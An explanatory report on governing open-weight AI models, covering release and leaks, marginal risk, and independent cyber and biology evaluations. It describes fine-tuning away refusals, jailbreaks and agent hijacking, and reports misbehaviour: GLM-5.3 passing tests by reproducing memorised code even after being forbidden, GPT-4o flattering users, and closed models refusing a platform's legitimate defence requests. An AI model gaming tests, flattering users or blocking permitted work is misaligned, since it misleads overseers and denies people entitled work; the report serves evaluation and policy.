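# Governing AI models already in circulation: independent evaluation, traceability and distribution standards

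## What control is lost when a model's weights are released, and what remains

A trained AI language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until those probabilities are good. The code that does the calculations is short by comparison, and much of it is public. The weights are the expensive part, and anyone who has the file can run the model and change it.

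OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, whether or not the developer also shares the training data and code. Usually the developer does not. Of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its definition of open-source AI. Even so, people who say "open-source AI" mostly mean open-weight models.

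In autumn 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company released the weights in early November on Hugging Face, a hosting platform that, like ModelScope, stores and distributes model files. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by about three months and that Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the strongest American open-weight model. Other prominent open-weight models include Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek's V4 family from China, and Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron from the United States. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

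### What a download contains

A model's file size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits that store each one, divided by eight. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version is too large for a single machine with consumer graphics cards, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* when the weights appeared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is far smaller, with 304 billion weights in 167 gigabytes (Willison, 2026), or about 4.4 bits per weight. The file would fit on an ordinary laptop's disk, but running it takes more memory than most laptops have.

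Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) make the distinction between having and using a model central to *Beyond Release*. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $200,000. By contrast, a model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1 could run on a personal computer.

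Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model offline, study its internal workings, train it further and give copies to others, without needing anything more from the developer.

### How copies multiply

Most of the models in circulation are derivatives of the original release. A derivative is a model made by changing another model, which is called its base model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can adapt a general model for medicine or for Southeast Asia. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (王, 2026) gives the multilingual Sea-Lion V4, which developers in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen, as an example of how open weights can be used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.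 Changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities is called tampering. Fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes weakens safeguards too, even when nobody intends it.

Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, as in the step from 5.6 to 1.4 terabytes above, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them, so the result has several parent models. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model can pick up much of the original's ability without containing any of its weights. Unlike quantization and merging, distillation doesn't require access to the original's weights, so it also works on closed models, and companies routinely distill their own. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that Google's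 Gemma is a distillation of Gemini.

Fine-tuning and quantization together multiply the number of versions in circulation. If ten people fine-tune one base model and each posts the result at full precision and in four quantized sizes, there are fifty new files, and anyone can modify any of them further.

### The controls that end with the download

OpenAI demonstrated both situations within four months. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version flattered people and went along with their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,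 which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT users did not have to install anything or know about the change.

On 5 August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. As it conceded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a determined attacker could now fine-tune the model to get around its refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues, who draw the same contrast, put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. That is about 100,000 a day. Suppose gpt-oss-120b had carried a flaw that took as long to notice and undo as GPT-4o's did, from Thursday to Tuesday. At that rate some half a million downloads would have gone out in the meantime, and OpenAI could not have called back any of them. (Downloads overstate the number of separate holders, since one company's servers may fetch the same file again and again.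 But a single holder is enough to repost it.)

The developer of a hosted model has five main controls, and release does not damage them all equally.

Filters, the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, are the safeguard most easily lost when weights are released. A developer can ship them with the weights, and they are well worth having for honest users, but a user who doesn't want them can choose not to run them. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are included in the release, and they last until someone trains them out.

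A developer that offers its model as a hosted service can tie every request to an account and block that account at any time. Once the weights are released, the developer can at most have the hosting platform ask people who they are before they download the file, and anyone who downloads it can pass it on to people who were never checked.

The developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, because requests and answers stay on the user's machine. It sees only the number of downloads and whatever people choose to tell it.

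After a model's weights are released, the developer can still publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to switch, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Careful companies will probably adopt it, but a person who wants the flaw will keep the old file. Derivatives of the flawed version also keep the flaw until their makers rebuild them.

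Withdrawing a released model is a weak form of control, but it has some value. Deleting the official page makes the model much harder to find, particularly for casual users, but every existing copy still works.

Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

### Leaked weights

Weights also become public through leaks. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta announced that it would share its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights as a torrent, which let people download them without Meta's approval. A thief, a careless partner or a disgruntled employee could leak the weights of any closed model.

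A company loses as much control over a model when its weights leak as when it releases them, but it is less prepared for a leak. A company that plans to publish weights can build safeguards into them and test what others could turn the model into before releasing it. A company that plans to keep its weights private may rely mostly on filters and account checks, which are not part of the leaked file. People who download leaked weights also haven't accepted a licence, and the company may have reasons to say as little as possible about the model.

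### Who still holds a lever

When a developer releases a model's weights, some of the control it loses passes to others. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the organisations that handle an open model between training and use, based on a workshop held in April 2024 by the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub. Its worked example is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. The developer can screen such material out of the training data, and whoever fine-tunes the model can add content filters. The hosting platform can enforce rules against models tailored to produce these images, an app's maker can build in detection and a reporting button, and social networks can limit the spread of images that get through. None of these measures is sufficient alone, and some of these actors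 will decline to help.

An inference provider is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a model in a product or process.

| Actor | What it can still do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before release: choose the data, test, delay or refuse. After: publish fixes and warnings | Copies that others already hold |
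| Hosting platform | Set conditions for download, label files, remove them | Other sites and private transfers |
| Maker of a derivative | Keep or restore safeguards, record what it changed | Its own willingness |
| Inference provider | Filter, log, check customers, block accounts, swap in a fixed version | Its own customers |
| Deployer | Narrow the task, screen requests and answers, take complaints | Its own product |
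| Outside evaluator | Test the same file that is in circulation and publish the results | It cannot compel anyone to act |
| Government | Impose duties, investigate, penalise | Foreign and anonymous users |

The inference provider's row lists nearly all the controls that OpenAI had over GPT-4o. This matters most for the largest models. Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, so much of its use has to pass through companies that could filter and monitor it if they chose to or were required to. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the concern with the largest open-weight models is mainly misuse by well-resourced actors. This is reassuring, but it probably won't last, because quantization and distillation lower hardware requirements.

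In a long chain, everybody can assume that somebody else did the checking, and Srikumar and colleagues cite research that found responsibilities being neglected for this reason. One company may also fill several roles. Hugging Face, for example, both stores files and runs models for users, and it has different powers in each role. Licences restrain only those who are willing to comply. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military users allegedly ignored the ban. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) take this case as evidence of how little a licence can enforce.

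### Prevent, detect, attribute, respond

Srikumar and colleagues sort fifteen measures into three categories: prevent, detect and respond. Attribution should be a fourth. They put digital signatures and fingerprints for models under prevention, which is a little odd, since a fingerprint helps people identify a model afterwards but doesn't stop anyone from misusing it.

Most of a developer's power over a model is the power to prevent harm by making it harder to do in the first place, and nearly all of that power ends when the weights are released. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports, for example, that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. The main question about any preventive measure is how much time, money and skill it takes to undo, because someone who has the weights will try to undo it.

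Detection means noticing that misuse is happening or that a dangerous derivative exists. There is no central log to search, so the evidence has to come from platforms, inference providers, victims and researchers. The effectiveness of a detection method is limited by the share of copies it covers.

Attribution means determining which model is involved, which base model it descends from, and who changed it. The record or evidence that establishes this is the model's provenance. An attribution method has to work after the fine-tuning and quantization that copies normally go through, and it must not identify the wrong developer.

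Responding means limiting the harm once someone has found it, by removing files, blocking accounts, issuing a fix, warning users or going to court. The important measures of a response are how fast it works and how many users it reaches. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o reached every user in about a day, and no response to a flaw in a downloadable model will come close to that.

### Marginal risk

A measure also has to be worth its cost, and for that one needs to know how much danger a given release adds. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a Stanford policy brief, poses it as a comparison with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. Written as a subtraction:

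marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Judging a release by its marginal risk is sensible, and nearly all the argument is about the baseline for comparison. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, then compared it with open models that were already out. On most of the tests, at least one existing model nearly matched it. That is decent evidence that the marginal risk was small. If anything, the comparison overstated the risk, because the existing models had not been fine-tuned in the same way.

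A closed model is harder to use as a baseline. On one test of practical biological know-how, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites this result to show how far the gap had narrowed. But the closed model sits behind filters and account checks. The baseline should be the help an attacker can actually get from it, which may be much less than its score suggests.

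The baseline also rises as more capable models are released. If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point, although the attacker's chance has risen by ten points in total. Since nobody can take back the earlier releases, the baseline never drops. Anyone who relies on marginal risk should therefore state which baseline they used and also track the total risk.

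### The benefits a measure has to weigh

Open weights also have substantial benefits, which Tse and colleagues group under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few companies and countries. Some research on a model's internal workings is impossible without the weights. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending data to anyone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Any safeguard that has to contact a server would prevent this offline use.

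Defenders need open models too. When Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, it first turned to closed frontier models, but their guardrails blocked its requests. By RedMonk's account, it then defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model. A rule that stripped security skills from every downloadable model would have denied Hugging Face that option without necessarily limiting the attackers.

Nobody really knows how much all this is worth in money. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they used estimates for open-source software and open science instead.

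## Testing a released model independently

Estimating a model's marginal risk requires measuring what the model can do, and the first measurements usually come from the developer. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported that the model was roughly level with American models that were two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results could differ without anyone misreporting a score, because DeepSeek and CAISI had chosen different tests.

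CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent to test its models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as they like without the developer watching. An outsider who buys ordinary access to a closed model sends every question to the developer, and filters may block the dangerous ones. To measure the full ability of closed American models, CAISI used versions, unavailable to ordinary customers, with those filters switched off.

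Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests and attributed this to how the model was hosted.

### Getting the model to show what it can do

An evaluator who has the weights must still choose between running them and using the developer's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the choice in detail. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai, and it warned that tests through a hosted service might come out differently, especially on safeguards. A service can add filters that are not in the file. It also receives the questions, which is a poor way to keep a private test private. For a model in circulation, the file is the right thing to test, because it is what people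 will still be running in two years' time. (A company that will only ever use the developer's service should want the service tested.)

Self-hosting leaves more room for mistakes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight rather than 16 because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. To check that neither quantization nor a wrong setting had hurt the model's performance, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced the scores.

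That check is sensible, but it can miss a lot. In October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute published tests of the next model, GLM-5.3, on ExploitBench. This public benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and earns up to 16 points according to how much control the exploit gains. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below its predecessor's 2.80.

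According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found from the logs that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings that controlled how the test software switched on the model's reasoning and carried it from one step to the next. With the same weights and tasks, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, almost fourteen times its earlier score, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. A check like CAISI's would probably not have caught this fault, since short questions don't require a model to carry its reasoning through many steps.

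Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the Japanese case is a good reason to treat any low score as a minimum. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special elicitation effort in its July study of open models and said that it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

The number of attempts and tokens a model is allowed also affects its results. CAISI measured GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 points on ExploitBench, but CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, whereas the Japanese institute allowed one. For long tasks, CAISI limits the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model working as an agent, in a loop with tools, rereads its whole history at every step, so CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. A run that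 writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new, uses 0.3 + 0.23 + 0.4 = 0.93 million weighted tokens, just under CAISI's limit of one million for two of its benchmarks.

All these tests left the model's trained-in refusals in place. Measuring what a model can do after someone has modified it requires separate tests.

### Public tests, private tests and memory

Anyone can rerun a public test, but the answers may be in the model's training data. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the alteration without understanding it. Cutting off internet access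 does not prevent this, and in a separate test the model kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular explicitly forbade it.

Private tests avoid most of this. In CAISI's unpublished PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing software faults, but at 44% and 60% on PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell just as steeply as DeepSeek, from 73% to 41%, so DeepSeek's drop does not show that it had trained on the public test. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones.

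Outsiders can't inspect a private test for errors or bias. CAISI partly addresses this by mixing public and private tests and by committing to the list of tests before seeing any results, so that it can't quietly drop tests whose results it dislikes.

The software around a model can affect test results more than the model itself. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models looked for one kind of access-control flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, ahead of two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built pipeline scored between 53% and 61%. Comparisons between models therefore have to hold the surrounding software fixed, as CAISI does.

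### Turning many tests into one score

CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model plays the part of a student with an ability θ, and each task is an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds on every task by e, or about 2.7. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full grid of results across models and tasks. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty separately from the models' abilities, a model can get a score even if it has attempted only some of the tasks.

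CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds were 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so the factor of 14 could be from about 11 to 18.

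A single ability number hides differences between domains. In the same evaluation, V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but scored 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges. The overall number also depends on CAISI's choice to weight five domains equally. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the cyber results alone are more useful, and CAISI fits a separate scale for them.

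### How far behind open models are

An evaluator turns a score into a gap in months by finding when the best closed models reached the same level.

CAISI's first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported separate results rather than a single lag. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the security tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

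Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40.0% on a standard set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so an evaluator working only in English would have missed most of the matches.

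In July 2026 the UK's AISI published its own measurement, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert with over ten years' experience. It also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack through a long chain of steps. AISI concluded that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

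| Evaluator | Open model | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

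The same model can be five months behind on one measure and eight on another, so a quoted gap means little unless the tests are named. Later figures differ by a similar amount. NIST put GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, about four months behind the leading American systems on cyber tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The same model trails by six to seven months on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

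A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability between the two models. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. Some evidence came soon after from GLM-5.3, an open model. AsiaOne reported that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos.

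### Reading one success in ten attempts

The joint study *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two results that are easy to misread. The first comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to data theft, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The second comes from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, where K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

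One in ten does not mean that the true success rate is 10%. The exact 95% interval contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed at least once in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.3%

The upper end is about 45%, the success rate at which the model would succeed at most once in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time. The ten attempts are therefore compatible both with a model that almost never completes the attack and with one that does so nearly half the time.

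For no successes in 41, the lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end is about 9%, found by solving (1 − p)^41 = 0.025. K3 could therefore still gain full control on about one such flaw in twelve. The interval also assumes that the test conditions were sound, so a fault like the one in the Japanese set-up would make it irrelevant.

K3's one success shows that it can complete the range. It is clearly weaker than the leading models at writing exploits, since they achieved code execution on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On the range, the best closed model succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Its confidence interval, 35% to 93%, overlaps with K3's, but two equally good models would produce a split as lopsided as one against seven only about once in fifty comparisons. K3 also completed fewer steps on average, 17 against 28.5, and this measure includes the failed attempts.

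K3 may still be harmful even if it usually fails, because an attacker can try again. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, while at 0.3% they give about a 5% chance. AISI put the price of a run of this length at roughly $46 for GLM-5.2, so 22 runs at a similar price would cost about $1,000.

At such prices, ten attempts is rather few. If a model succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 5% and 18%. Evaluators have other costs, such as staff and computing time, but more runs seem worth paying for when governments will quote the result.

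A score that counts tasks completed at least once shows what a model can do, but not how reliably. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

### Objections to these evaluations

The simulated networks are easier than real ones. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for a noisy attack, and a working route built in by its designers. In a real company, the first few of those 22 attempts might well have set off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI therefore claimed only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it initial access. ExploitBench is also simplified, because it runs V8 without the browser's other protections. These tests are more reliable for comparing models than for forecasting what they could do on real networks, because every model faces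 the same simplified conditions. It is also not always clear why a model stalls on a range. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on the model chosen for comparison, so a figure means little unless that model is named. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar quality and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had performed similarly on its hacking tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a factor of 45. CAISI's figure suits a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, while AISI's is more useful for showing how quickly last year's best hacking ability has become cheap.

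CAISI's independence from its government is a harder problem. Its announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since been renamed, and its mandate includes evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The model assessments that NIST lists since September 2025 all concern Chinese models. Readers have good reason to be wary of what CAISI chooses to test and how officials present the results.

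The measurements themselves look fairly trustworthy. CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which succeeded. Its results also agree reasonably well with other people's. Z.ai reported about 8.70 points for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the Japanese institute's 8.34. CAISI's 9.8 is higher, about as expected from keeping the best of three tries. Open weights allow this kind of cross-check. A Chinese university could repeat the public tests but not PortBench, which is private, so the objection to private tests and the objection about national interest reinforce each other.

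CAISI compares open models with unfiltered closed models, which measures ability but not marginal risk, the risk added by releasing the open model. Attackers who use closed models face filters, so an open model four months behind the frontier may already be the best tool they can get.

### What a result can change once the weights are out

A government's power to require tests depends on its laws, but published results can change what buyers, defenders and developers do.

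CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement. Private buyers can also use the published results when deciding what to buy. For a company planning to let an agent read its email, the hijacking results matter more than the mathematics results. For organisations considering Kimi K3 as an agent, TechInformed points to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends deciding who can stop the system before connecting it to real data, and giving it minimal, temporary access.

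A warning about a model helps only people who know they are running it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. One section of its recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running". The committee also cautioned that these models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

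Warnings could come faster, though probably not as fast as some people want. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The Chinese magazine 文化纵横, which ran a translation, said the report argues from American interests and urged readers to approach it critically. The deadline may also be too short. CAISI published on Kimi K3 seven days after launch, with a reduced set of tests, and took 22 days for GLM-5.2 and 34 for GLM-5.3. Evaluators can run a benchmark in three days, but they may not have time to check the reason for a score, such as a model scoring 0.61 because it never submitted its answers.

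Defenders can use the results to decide what to fix first. Security teams already rank flaws by severity and by whether attackers are exploiting them, and Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests also considering what open models can do. When a model exploits a new flaw in testing, the team first confirms from the submitted code which weakness it used. The team then checks whether the organisation runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it and whether anyone has installed the patch. The institute has not tested whether this improves prioritisation, and it warns against postponing a fix merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Anthropic used some of that time to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

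Testing can also affect the next release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, to test it and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The model also refused nothing in Irregular's attack scenarios. The joint assessment of K3 may also have led Moonshot to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a little over three months later, but the connection is unclear.

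## Testing what a model can do after others change it

One of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b consists of long written questions about building a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, which showed that its refusals worked but not how much it knew. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to be as good at biology as possible, and that copy beat the experts (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

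A faulty test set-up, like the one in Japan's first tests of GLM-5.3, is one reason to treat a low score as a minimum. Tampering is another. What matters for misuse is

worst-case ability = the highest score among all the versions an attacker could make

An attacker can use a released model as it is or change it first, so the released model's score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with it. In a tampering evaluation, the tester also makes and tests some changed versions. The result is still a lower bound, because nobody can try every possible change, but it should be much closer to the true level. In tests on the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the gap between models with and without their safeguards widened with model size, probably because small models have little dangerous ability even when they don't refuse requests.

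### Designing the test

The result depends heavily on who the tester assumes will tamper with the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group that can collect specialised data, has good training software and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. They also assumed that the group could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since otherwise the release would hardly matter to it. The computing budget does not clearly separate this group from OpenAI, which used 2.1 million hours of H100 processor time to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The group must therefore mostly lack know-how and data.

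A person can misuse a model that someone else has changed. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, pointed out a case that OpenAI had placed out of scope. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had assumed might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the new weights. Someone with no budget could then download them. This seems a serious omission for an open-weight model, because unskilled users can use any version that more skilled users choose to share.

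The tester also has to choose which changes to cover. Wallace and colleagues covered training that removes refusals and training that adds ability in a dangerous field. The second can happen by accident when someone improves a model at ordinary science or security work. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including merging, quantization, distillation and pruning, which removes parts of the network. Software around the model also matters, because a model that can search the web may answer questions it could not answer from its weights alone.

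How much effort to allow is partly a question of money, but testing a model at several levels of effort is more informative than testing it at one. If the score is still rising when the tester stops, the model's maximum score is higher than the last one measured. If the score has been flat for a while, more of the same effort probably won't raise it. METR asked OpenAI for curves showing scores against the computing used for each answer, and OpenAI supplied them for one evaluation, in which the scores stayed flat.

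A tester can use a fixed baseline, such as the score of human experts, or a moving one, such as the best open-weight model available. A moving baseline is hard to get right because a fair comparison would put the rival models through the same modifications, which multiplies the cost by the number of rivals.

A released model file stays the same, but people find better ways to modify it and build better tools to attach to it. A developer should therefore repeat the evaluation when a better modification technique or an unusually capable derivative appears.

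### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI first made a copy of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and did about as well as the original on general tests. It then further trained one copy for biology, with web search, and another for hacking.

OpenAI compared them with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

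The biology copy improved a great deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. Its clearest weakness was finding faults in laboratory procedures. One test used 52 procedures that scientists had written up from their own work and that were not online. No model reached 36.4%, the score that marked the top fifth of a comparison group of 12 other experts with doctorates. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI, in which the biology copy averaged 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web search.

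Training for hacking achieved very little. The copy practised on 264 puzzles that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. It did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Other ways of drawing out ability added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching source code offline, but would be very conspicuous on a live network.

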